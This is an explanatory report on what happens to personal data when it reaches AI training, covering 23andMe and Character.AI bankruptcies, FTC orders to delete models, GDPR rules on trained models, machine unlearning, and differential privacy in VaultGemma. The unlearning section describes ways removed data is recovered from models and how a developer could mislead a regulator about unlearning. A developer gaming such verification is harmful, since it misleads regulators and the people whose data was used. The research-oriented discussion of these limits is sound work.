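The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, holding data on about 15 million customers. It had disclosed in its privacy policy that it might sell or transfer their information in a bankruptcy. That June, a judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of the company. The non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. California opposed the sale.

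Unlike Spirit's employees, 23andMe's customers had agreed on paper to what happened to their data. That agreement was weak, since few people buying an ancestry test read the policy or think about the company going bankrupt. The option to delete their data was more useful, and nearly two million customers had asked to use it by the time of the sale. Spirit's employees had no such option. Deletion did less for customers' relatives, who could not remove a file that also reveals facts about them.

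The two cases also show an awkward feature of the 2005 rule, which applies only when a company's policy forbids a transfer. A company that promises never to sell its customers' data faces the ombudsman and a harder hearing, while one that reserves the right to sell can largely avoid both. Careful lawyers will advise companies to reserve that right, as Assembled's terms do, so the rule protects fewer customers as companies learn how it works.

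Bankruptcy can weaken other remedies. British regulators fined 23andMe £2.31 million over a breach of customers' genetic data, but suspended enforcement until the bankruptcy was settled, according to PPC Land. California sued over the exposed profiles in May 2026, nearly a year after the judge approved the sale.

Character.AI, whose users hold long and often intimate conversations with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chats are closer to what AI developers want than genetic profiles are. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale of these chats. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, but the bid still needed court approval. The service will continue, and users' data will move with it.

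These users are consumers, so the Code's protections can apply to them, and unlike Spirit's former staff, who have no account with Google, they will still have an account with the company that holds their chats. Character.AI has said that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. Leaving out whole accounts is much safer than trying to clean them, as the Spirit settlement did with medical files, but it protects only the children whose real age the company knows.

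## Federal Trade Commission orders to delete models

The Spirit settlement does not cover what happens if Google trains a model on a record it should never have received. Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has ordered several smaller companies to destroy wrongly obtained data and the models they had built on it. None of these models was a large language model, and no frontier developer is known to have received such an order.

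### How a broken promise becomes a case

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It does not mention privacy, but a company deceives people if it promises to keep their data to itself and then shares it. The Commission used this reasoning against Toysmart in 2000.

Commissioner Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* in the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica sets out the test for deception. The Commission asks what the company claimed, whether the claim was false or misleading, and whether it was material, meaning likely to affect people's choices. It presumes that any express claim is material. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise, but it must cause or be likely to cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

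If the billing firm had told patients that it used their details only for billing, licensing its archive to a developer would be a fairly simple deception case. If it had told them nothing, the Commission would have to argue that the firm's silence was misleading or that the sale was unfair. The clerk's sick colleague received no promise. The Act also excludes airlines and most non-profits, so the Commission could not have brought such a case against Spirit while it was operating, or against many American hospitals.

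Most cases end in a consent order, in which the company accepts binding terms without admitting wrongdoing. If it later breaks those terms, it can face a civil penalty for each violation.

### Four orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, paid for a personality survey on Facebook. At first, half the participants refused to share their profiles, so the survey added an assurance that the app would not download their names "or any other identifiable information". But the app collected their Facebook IDs, which link to their profiles. It also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had never interacted with the app. The survey's developer trained an algorithm on the participants' answers and Facebook "likes", used it to estimate the friends' personalities from their likes alone, and matched the results to voter records.

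Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the Commission's analysis in the Federal Register (2021), Everalbum told users that the app would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, and that the company would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. But until April 2019, the app in most places had face recognition on by default and gave users no way to turn it off. The company also kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. Four times it used images from users' photos to develop face recognition, and in one case the resulting technology went into a product it sold to businesses.

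WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. American law requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Kurbo's sign-up page told younger children to join through a parent, but the FTC alleged that the process encouraged them to claim to be older. Hundreds later corrected their birth dates to show they were under 13 and kept their access.

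The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, without telling customers. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent people. The FTC brought the case on grounds of unfairness, not over a promise about the photos, although Rite Aid had also broken a 2010 order on data security.

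| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Data collected through the app, and any work product that originated from it in whole or in part, including "algorithms or equations" | 10 days |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| | Face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) made without express consent, and any model or algorithm developed in whole or in part with users' biometric information, which includes photos | 90 days |
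| WW (2022) | Children's personal information held without parental notice and consent | 30 days |
| | Any model or algorithm developed in whole or in part with the children's information | 90 days |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Customers' photos and videos from the face recognition system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them in whole or in part | 45 days |

What a company must delete depends on the exact wording of the order. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum could keep the face embeddings of users who consented within 90 days, but there was no such exception for its models. The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica covered everything the app had collected from consumers, which would include the data of survey takers' friends, although the deception claim concerned only the survey takers. Of these orders, it comes closest to helping someone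 like the patient in the billing archive, whom nobody promised anything.

The orders also differ on models built from other models. If a developer trains a new model on the answers of one it has been told to destroy, the new model never processes the original data. It might therefore escape the Everalbum and WW definitions, which cover models developed "using" the information. Rite Aid's order covers models "derived" from the data, so it would be harder to argue that the new model falls outside it.

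Rite Aid also had to find every outside party, except government bodies, that had received the photos or anything built on them, and instruct it to delete all of that material. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required Rite Aid to demand written confirmation and send the replies to the Commission. A contributor selling an archive through a chain of brokers could write the same duty into its contract.

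### Why destroy the model

Deleting only the data would let a company keep most of what it gained. Once Everalbum had trained its face recognition, it had much less need for the photos. Rebecca Slaughter, then the Commission's acting chair, compared model deletion to making a company repay money it earned by deception. She argued that violators should give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits" (quoted by the law firm Weil, 2021).

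The Commission had not always required deletion. Commissioner Rohit Chopra complained in the Federal Register that its 2019 settlements with Google and Facebook had let the companies keep technology improved with data they had obtained or used unlawfully. Everalbum paid no penalty, so the main consequence of its settlement was losing its models. Deletion became more important in April 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could not use its usual route through the federal courts to recover money for consumers.

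Deleting a model is similar to repaying money, but repaid money can go to the customers, whereas deletion gives them only an end to the model's use. Deletion can also destroy value that the company earned honestly. This mattered little for a face recognition model built on the users' own photos, but it would matter a great deal for a model trained on the public web and one billing firm's email.

### Untested law and sworn statements

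No court has decided whether the Commission can make an unwilling company destroy a model. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled. The National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* notes that a Commission opinion carries more weight as precedent than a settlement. The Commission issued an opinion with its Cambridge Analytica order, but the company was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued against the order. The opinion, written by Phillips, relies on the Commission's broad power to prevent similar violations and does not separately justify destroying algorithms.

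The United States has no general privacy statute for companies. WW paid $1.5 million because the law on children's data allows penalties for a first offence, which Section 5 of the FTC Act normally doesn't. In a letter about Everalbum, the FTC urged Congress to change that.

Compliance is hard to prove, because a company can show that it deleted a file but can't show that no copy exists. The orders rely mainly on statements sworn under penalty of perjury. Cambridge Analytica's affiliate had already certified to Facebook that it deleted the data, but the Commission later found that other people or companies still held the data or models built on it. Everalbum's order goes further by letting the Commission inspect records and interview willing staff. After the non-profit World Privacy Forum submitted comments, the Commission also promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report with trade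 secrets removed, according to the Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

The most recent case most closely resembles a firm licensing its archive. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos, with demographic and location data, to Clarifai, a start-up that trained face recognition models on them. Clarifai's founder had asked for the data in an email that mentioned OkCupid's "HUGE amount of awesome data", and some OkCupid executives were Clarifai investors. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer.

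The Commission began investigating after a newspaper report in 2019 and settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) describes an order that bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data. They paid no penalty because the Commission had no power to impose one. The Commission did not accuse Clarifai of anything.

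Clarifai certified to the Commission in April that it had deleted the data, and told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. Reuters asked how many models there were and how long Clarifai had used them, but got no answer (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). Clarifai had held the photos for up to twelve years. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, so an order issued twelve years after the developer got the data would apply mainly to later models built with the first one's help.

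The OkCupid case also shows a weakness in relying on promises. The Commission pursued OkCupid because OkCupid had made the promise, although Clarifai benefited. To act against the developer in the billing case, the Commission would have to show that the developer itself misled people or acted unfairly, perhaps by buying text it had reason to know the firm could not sell.

### One archive in a frontier model

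The billing archive's two billion tokens would be 1/15,000 of a 30-trillion-token training set. The Everalbum definition covers a model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so on a literal reading the developer would have 90 days to destroy the whole model. Destroying it would be very expensive and would take the model away from all its users, including people who had never heard of the firm.

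A developer would probably fight such an order, and it could cite a 1946 Supreme Court decision. The Commission had ordered a company to stop selling coats under the name Alpacuna, which might suggest that they contained vicuña, an expensive wool. The Court sent the case back because a brand name is a valuable asset, and the Commission had to consider whether a less drastic remedy, such as an explanation on the label, would protect buyers. A developer that could roll back to an earlier version of its model or make the model unlearn the text could likewise argue that the model is a valuable asset and that the Commission must consider those remedies before ordering deletion.

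However, a regulator should count all the wrongly obtained text together, because each archive alone is a tiny share. If a developer bought 3,000 archives of this size from firms with no right to sell them, the archives would make up a fifth of its training text, yet the developer could call each one trivial. The regulator should also ask which stage of training used the text, since an archive too small to matter in pre-training can account for most of what a fine-tuned billing assistant learned.

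### Retraining, rolling back and filtering

Retraining without the archive is the only complete remedy, provided the developer finds every copy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that this remedy is durable. The researchers removed text about biological threats before pre-training 6.9-billion-parameter models, which then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of such text. Someone trying to recover the billing firm's emails would have far less text to train on.

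Developers regularly train new models, so an order could ban the archive from the next model and set a date for retiring the old one, instead of requiring immediate retraining. The patient would wait longer for the old model to be withdrawn, but the developer would spend little on extra training and users would keep a working product. The order should also bar the developer from training the new model on the old one's answers.

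Rolling back to an earlier saved version is practical after fine-tuning but usually not after pre-training, because developers shuffle their data, which scatters each archive through the run. A developer could plan for rollback by saving licensed archives for the last 5% of the run. Removing them would then mean repeating about 5% of the pre-training computation, plus all the fine-tuning that followed. However, models are most likely to memorise text they see late in training, so this plan makes a leak more likely before anyone asks for removal.

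An output filter takes hours or days to install and is a sensible temporary measure while a regulator decides what else to order. But the developer keeps what it gained from the data, and the filter relies on stored text or a fingerprint of it, which conflicts with an order to delete the data.

Developers can also design a model so that each contributor's part is separate and easy to remove, as in FlexOlmo, but a regulator can't impose that design on a model already trained.

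### What unlearning leaves behind

In a typical unlearning method, the developer trains the model a little more to make the unwanted text less probable rather than more, and also trains it on other text to keep it useful.

Researchers have repeatedly recovered information that unlearning methods were supposed to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of quantisation, the routine practice of rounding a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits each.

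The rounding undoes the unlearning because methods that protect the model's other abilities change each weight only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.309, and the nearest permitted values are 0.30 and 0.35. Both numbers round to 0.30, so the rounded weight is the same with or without unlearning. Larger changes would survive rounding but would put the model's other abilities at more risk.

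In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The facts used for retraining did not help it guess the rest, so any improvement had to come from information still in the weights. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pre-training. Tests that used facts added by fine-tuning made unlearning look more effective than it was. A developer could therefore give a regulator a misleadingly good impression by adding a few documents through fine-tuning, unlearning them, and presenting the result.

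Neither test used a frontier model or a private archive, and recovering a fact is easier than recovering an email word for word. Still, the tests are strong evidence that a model's ordinary answers don't prove removal. Fine-tuning commercial models also recovered book passages in 2026, but that is weaker evidence because the developers had not tried to make the models unlearn the books.

More thorough unlearning methods require more computing. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that applies unlearning to a model, adds random noise to a copy of its weights, and trains the noisy copy to imitate the unlearned model. In small experiments on artificial languages and arithmetic, this resisted recovery of the unlearned material as well as retraining did, and used 60 to 80% as much computing.

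If a regulator accepts unlearning instead of deletion, it should have an outside tester round the model's weights and briefly train the model on similar text before checking whether it still retains the archive. Planted documents containing random codes would help with this check. If the unlearning worked, those codes should rank no higher in the model's predictions than unused codes from the same random draw, so the tester would not need a second frontier model for comparison.

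### Warnings about customers' data

In January 2024 the FTC warned companies that sell access to models they host. It noted that business customers may reveal internal documents and their own users' data to these providers, which could also infer a customer's size and growth from its usage. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the Commission said it could act against a provider that left out important facts about how it collected and used data, or that broke a promise not to train on customers' data, wherever it had made that promise. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain such promises, so a breach could lead to a Commission case as well as a contract dispute.

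The next month, the FTC said it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start training AI on people's data it has already collected and tell them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its privacy policy. Suppose the billing firm uploaded its emails in 2023 under terms that ruled out training. On this view, the supplier would risk breaking the law if it quietly changed its policy in 2026 and started training on those emails.

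These warnings were not binding, and the Commission's leadership has since changed. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported in 2025 that the agency had removed at least three AI-related posts from Khan's time as chair, though the one it named was about open-weight models. The Commission still enforces privacy promises, as it did against OkCupid, but it seems less committed to ordering companies to delete models. Law360 called deletion the agency's emerging preferred method after the Rite Aid case, but the reported OkCupid terms don't include it.

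The Commission is now also investigating frontier developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the Commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the Commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

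These are demands for information, not findings that anyone broke the law, and the Commission can close an investigation without bringing a case. If it investigated training data, it would probably start with the privacy policies, because a deception case needs a promise to compare with what the company did.

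## European data protection rules applied to trained models

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, including training a model on private emails. European regulators can therefore act even when a company has broken no promise about the data, while the US Federal Trade Commission usually can't. Whether the GDPR still covers the model after training depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

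Suppose a Dutch retailer licenses its customer-service emails to an AI developer. If the trained model contains personal data, every company that runs it needs a legal basis for doing so, and a customer can ask the developer to erase her details from it. If it doesn't, she keeps her rights over the emails and anything a chatbot writes about her, but has none over the model.

### Does a model contain personal data?

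Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* explains that a model processes the name "Mia Müller" as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns that "ller" often follows "Mü". The authority considers this a fact about German rather than about a woman called Mia Müller. The paper contrasts these fragments with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had treated as personal data because they point to a particular person.

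The authority knew that researchers had extracted training text from models. It argued that the only means of identification that count under the law are those that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort. An attack takes expertise, the attacker needs the training data to check that the output is genuine, and breaking through a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. On this view, a company that stores a model on its server has no data protection duties for the model itself. The developer still needs a legal basis for the training.

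Hamburg's token argument would also exclude data that is clearly personal. A computer stores a scanned letter as numbers describing dots, and no single dot is about anyone, but the letter is still personal data because the computer can reconstruct it. Whether a model contains personal data likewise depends on whether someone can recover the information, and the evidence on this has become less favorable to Hamburg's position. Researchers got a model fine-tuned on clinical notes to copy passages from patients' records by supplying details found on an appointment reminder. Someone who already knows the patient could believe the output without checking the training data. Hamburg's position is much stronger for an email that appears once in the data for a huge pre-training run.

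Other regulators did not follow Hamburg. By October 2024, the data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, had taken the view that the numbers inside an AI system may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators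 must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who get hold of the model without permission.

A model designed to output personal data from its training, such as one fine-tuned to mimic a person's voice, can never count as anonymous. Whether other models do depends partly on who has access to them. Regulators may require tougher tests for a public model, which an unknown number of people can use in unknown ways, than for an assistant that only a retailer's staff can use.

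The EDPB does not put a number on "insignificant", but because the test covers every person, a general-purpose model would be unlikely to pass it. A frontier chatbot can usually say from its training where a famous politician was born, and that birthplace is personal data. The model would therefore not be anonymous even if it could reveal nothing about the retailer's customers. A small model trained only to sort emails by topic would be much more likely to pass.

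A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB tells regulators to look for:

- how the developer chose its sources, and what personal data it filtered out or replaced with codes before training
- whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, and how the amount of training data compares with the number of parameters
- which attacks it tested, who ran the tests, when, and with what results
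- its risk assessments, and any advice from its data protection officer
- what it told the companies that deploy the model about the remaining risks.

Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attack tested. If the records are not detailed enough for a regulator to confirm the claim, the regulator can treat that as a breach in itself. The retailer should use the licence to require the developer to supply these records, since the retailer may have to defend its decision to hand over the emails.

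### When the training was unlawful

If the developer had no legal basis for training on the emails, a regulator can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model. Each measure must be proportionate, so the regulator weighs the risk to customers, the volume of data and whether retraining would solve the problem. American deletion orders are harder for the company to contest because they cover any model built even partly on the data.

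Without such an order, the EDPB leaves the regulator to decide in each case whether the developer may keep running a model that retains the customers' data. However, the unlawful training counts against a developer that relies on its own interests to justify using the model.

If a bank licenses a trained model, it must check for itself where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. It should check more thoroughly when its use of the model poses a greater risk to the people whose data was used in training. Hamburg's data protection authority would hold only the developer responsible.

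The developer could also make the model anonymous before anyone used it. The EDPB considers that the GDPR would then not apply to running the model, and that the earlier breach would not make running it unlawful. The regulator could still punish the training, but the developer would keep a product built on emails it had no right to use, the result American regulators wanted to prevent. This loophole is limited because anonymity is hard to prove. National law can be stricter, and the EDPB notes that Italy bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

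### Why earlier consent rarely covers training

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so a signed staff handbook is weak evidence of consent. A patient who signs a surgical consent form agrees to the operation. The hospital normally keeps the medical record on other legal grounds, such as the need to provide care. Neither the form nor those grounds cover training a company's model.

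A customer's consent does not cover other people mentioned in her emails, such as a neighbour she complains about. The GDPR allows people to consent to broad areas of scientific research, but this helps a biobank much more than a retailer.

### The legitimate interests test

The retailer would probably rely on *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that allows a company to use personal data without consent if it passes a three-step test. The retailer must pass the test to hand over the emails, and the developer must pass it to train on them. Both must also deal with purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, because customers wrote to get help with their furniture.

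A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. "Improving AI" is too vague, but "training an assistant to draft replies about deliveries and refunds" would qualify. The EDPB gives a conversational assistant as an example of an acceptable interest.

The processing must be necessary, which means that the emails help achieve the aim and no less intrusive method would achieve it just as well. The developer rarely needs real names, so it should replace them with invented ones. The retailer also can't justify supplying all 2 million emails if the assistant stops improving after 200,000.

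Asking customers first may also be less intrusive. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the CJEU pointed out that the association could have asked them first. The retailer has its customers' addresses, and if the customers who wrote a tenth of the emails agreed, it would have the 200,000 it needs. Customers who agree might write different kinds of email from those who don't, but this matters little for questions about late deliveries.

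**Do the customers' interests outweigh the company's?** The customers wrote privately to a shop and have no relationship with the developer. Some will have explained that they cannot afford the next instalment, and the EDPB considers the use of financial information likely to have serious effects on people. It also warns that customers do not necessarily expect training just because a privacy policy mentions it.

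The retailer can improve its position only with safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. It could email every customer, wait two months before supplying any data, and leave out anyone who objects, without requiring a reason. The developer could let people report when the model repeats someone's personal details.

With these safeguards, the retailer would probably pass the test for an assistant that only its own staff use. It would probably fail if the developer wanted the emails for a general-purpose model, because the purpose would be vague, the model would be open to the public, and customers would have no reason to expect their emails to be used this way.

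The GDPR bans the use of health data and other sensitive categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, so legitimate interests alone cannot justify it. A retailer's customer emails might contain such data, for example when a customer mentions that he needs a higher chair after a stroke. The CJEU has held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. The retailer would have to screen the emails before supplying them, and software will miss some of the sensitive ones. Read strictly, the rule could block the use of almost any large email archive.

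### When a service provider becomes responsible

The retailer probably stores its emails with a helpdesk software company. That company is a *processor*, meaning that it handles data on the instructions of the controller, here the retailer. If it uses the emails to train a model for its own product, it decides the purpose itself, so Article 28 of the GDPR treats it as a controller for that training. It then needs its own legal basis and must answer directly to customers and regulators.

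The retailer may also be responsible. If it signed a contract letting the supplier use customer data to "improve its services", it has allowed another controller to use its customers' emails and must be able to justify that. If the contract forbade such use, the supplier has broken the contract as well as the law.

### Coded data and the SRB ruling

The retailer might pseudonymise the emails by replacing each customer's name with a code and keeping the key to itself. In September 2025 the CJEU ruled on whether such data is still personal for a recipient that lacks the key.

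The case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form without having told the people who wrote them. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

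According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court found that a personal opinion always relates to the person who expressed it. It also found that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them at the time, so the SRB should have told them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

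The ruling may help developers. Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025), a law firm's analysis, suggests that some pseudonymised training data may now fall outside the GDPR for the company receiving it. The retailer benefits much less, because it still holds the emails as personal data. It needs a legal basis for supplying them and must tell its customers who the recipients are, even if the developer could never identify those customers.

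### The 2026 anonymisation guidelines

In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidance on how to apply the ruling, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, replacing advice from 2014. The guidelines set out three criteria. Data that meets all three is anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis.

*No Record Isolation* requires that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. Suppose the retailer gives each customer a code that stays the same across all her emails. A customer who bought a green sofa in March, reported a broken leg in April and moved to Utrecht in June is almost certainly unique, so the emails fail this requirement. As with Spirit's archive, a new code for each conversation would help, though a long complaint can be unique by itself.

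*No Linkage* concerns whether someone could match a record with information about the same person held elsewhere, such as a courier's delivery list or a customer's public review of a sofa. Data is more likely to pass this test if nobody has recorded the same facts anywhere else.

*No Inference* requires that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. Totals of the kind common in business archives can allow such conclusions. In the EDPB's example, a company's six engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report lists the cost of a team of five of them as €480,000, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

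A conclusion about a person does not count under the criterion if it comes only from general patterns. The EDPB suggests checking this by producing the data again without that person's records. If the same conclusion is still possible, it did not come from their data. The criterion also covers trained models, so a model does not meet it if someone can prompt the model with what they know about a customer and get back something new that comes from her emails. Retraining a frontier model once for each customer, with that customer's data removed, would be far too expensive, but a developer could compare customers in the training data with similar customers who were left out.

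Several other points are stricter than many data suppliers will expect:

- A contractual ban on identifying people is not equivalent to a legal ban and can only supplement technical protection. Google's promise over Spirit's archive would therefore carry limited weight.
- If one person in a dataset is identifiable and the company doesn't separate that record, the whole dataset counts as personal data.
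- If a recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who could identify people, the data is personal for the recipient too.
- A processor can't claim that coded data is anonymous for it while the client it works for can identify the customers.

The EDPB also warns that AI agents will make identification easier, so data that counts as anonymous today may not later. This weakens the Hamburg data protection authority's argument that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort.

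The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The GDPR may also change under the proposed Digital Omnibus, which would confirm that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI training and make an exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets despite precautions. In July 2026 the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) described the proposal's GDPR provisions, including the definition of personal data, as still under discussion. The proposal is not yet law, so the existing GDPR text still applies.

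### Enforcement so far

Italy's regulator, the Garante, went furthest, temporarily banning ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice and let users opt out of training. In late 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that it had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis" (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*).

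A court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. This removed the only penalty, but the court did not decide whether the training was lawful. A company with a main office in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator, its *lead authority*. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024, before the Garante had finished its case, the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base. The court held that the Garante should therefore have passed the file to Ireland (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

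Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian fine as the only final GDPR decision about the period when generative AI reached the public. When the judgment came out, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could still appeal it.

Ireland's regulator has achieved more by going to court and negotiating. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September without a ruling. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training. In June 2024 it had also persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the model's output.

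These interventions changed what companies did but set no precedent on when training is lawful. They also concerned people's posts and chats on the companies' own services. A customer of the furniture retailer would find it harder to get a regulator's attention, because she would first have to discover that a developer had her emails.

### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act is meant to make it easier to find out what data a model was trained on. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, using a European Commission template. Developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires something similar for generative AI systems offered to Californians and released since the start of 2022.

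| | EU training summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer has such licences, and for what kinds of content, such as text or images | Whether the developer bought or licensed any datasets |
| Other private datasets | Names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | The sources or owners of the datasets |
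| Personal information | Whether the developer trained on data from users of its own services | Whether the datasets include personal information |

The EU template asks developers to list the main website domains they copied, but it asks for much less detail about private data. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, which can include the identity of a data supplier. If a retailer licensed its customers' text to a developer, the customers could read that the developer had licensed text without learning that it was theirs.

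AB 2013 has better disclosure requirements, because they cover who owns the datasets and whether they contain personal information. But it requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer might name its sources as "commercial data suppliers". Neither law requires the developer to contact anyone. The retailer knows who bought the emails and who wrote them, so its GDPR duty to tell customers is more useful to those customers than either summary.

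## VaultGemma and training under differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of training data can change a model, and European regulators treat its use as evidence that the model may be anonymous. The best-known language model trained this way from the start is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025 for anyone to download. Google pre-trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that it used for a Gemma 2 model.

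### The definition

Suppose a developer could train a billing assistant twice, once on the whole archive and once without the clerk's message. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires any given result to be almost as likely in one run as in the other. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and any set O of possible outcomes,

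Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, and e² is about 7.4. If the model would complete the patient's name with the amount owed once in a million tries without the message in its training data, it could do so at most 7.4 times in a million with the message included, plus δ. Ignoring δ, someone who initially thought it equally likely that the message was or wasn't in the data could never justifiably become more than 88% sure. This guarantee is weaker than the word "private" suggests, but it is an upper bound, and real attacks usually do worse.

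The δ allows for cases where the factor fails. VaultGemma's δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. Its training data came to roughly 13 billion sequences of text, so a procedure that published each sequence with that probability would leak about one of them. VaultGemma's training doesn't fail that abruptly, but a contributor should still distrust any δ much larger than one divided by the number of units.

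The limit applies whatever an attacker already knows, and it continues to apply if someone steals the weights or fine-tunes the model further.

### Clipping and noise

Google trained VaultGemma with an algorithm called DP-SGD, which changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. A program draws a random batch of sequences, giving each one the same small chance of selection. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences.
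2. For each sequence separately, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers (one per weight) showing how to adjust the weights to predict that sequence better. Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to that limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 is divided by 5. An email full of unpredictable details may produce a long gradient, and clipping stops it from counting for more than any other text.
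4. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry. For VaultGemma, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the limit.
5. It divides the total by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

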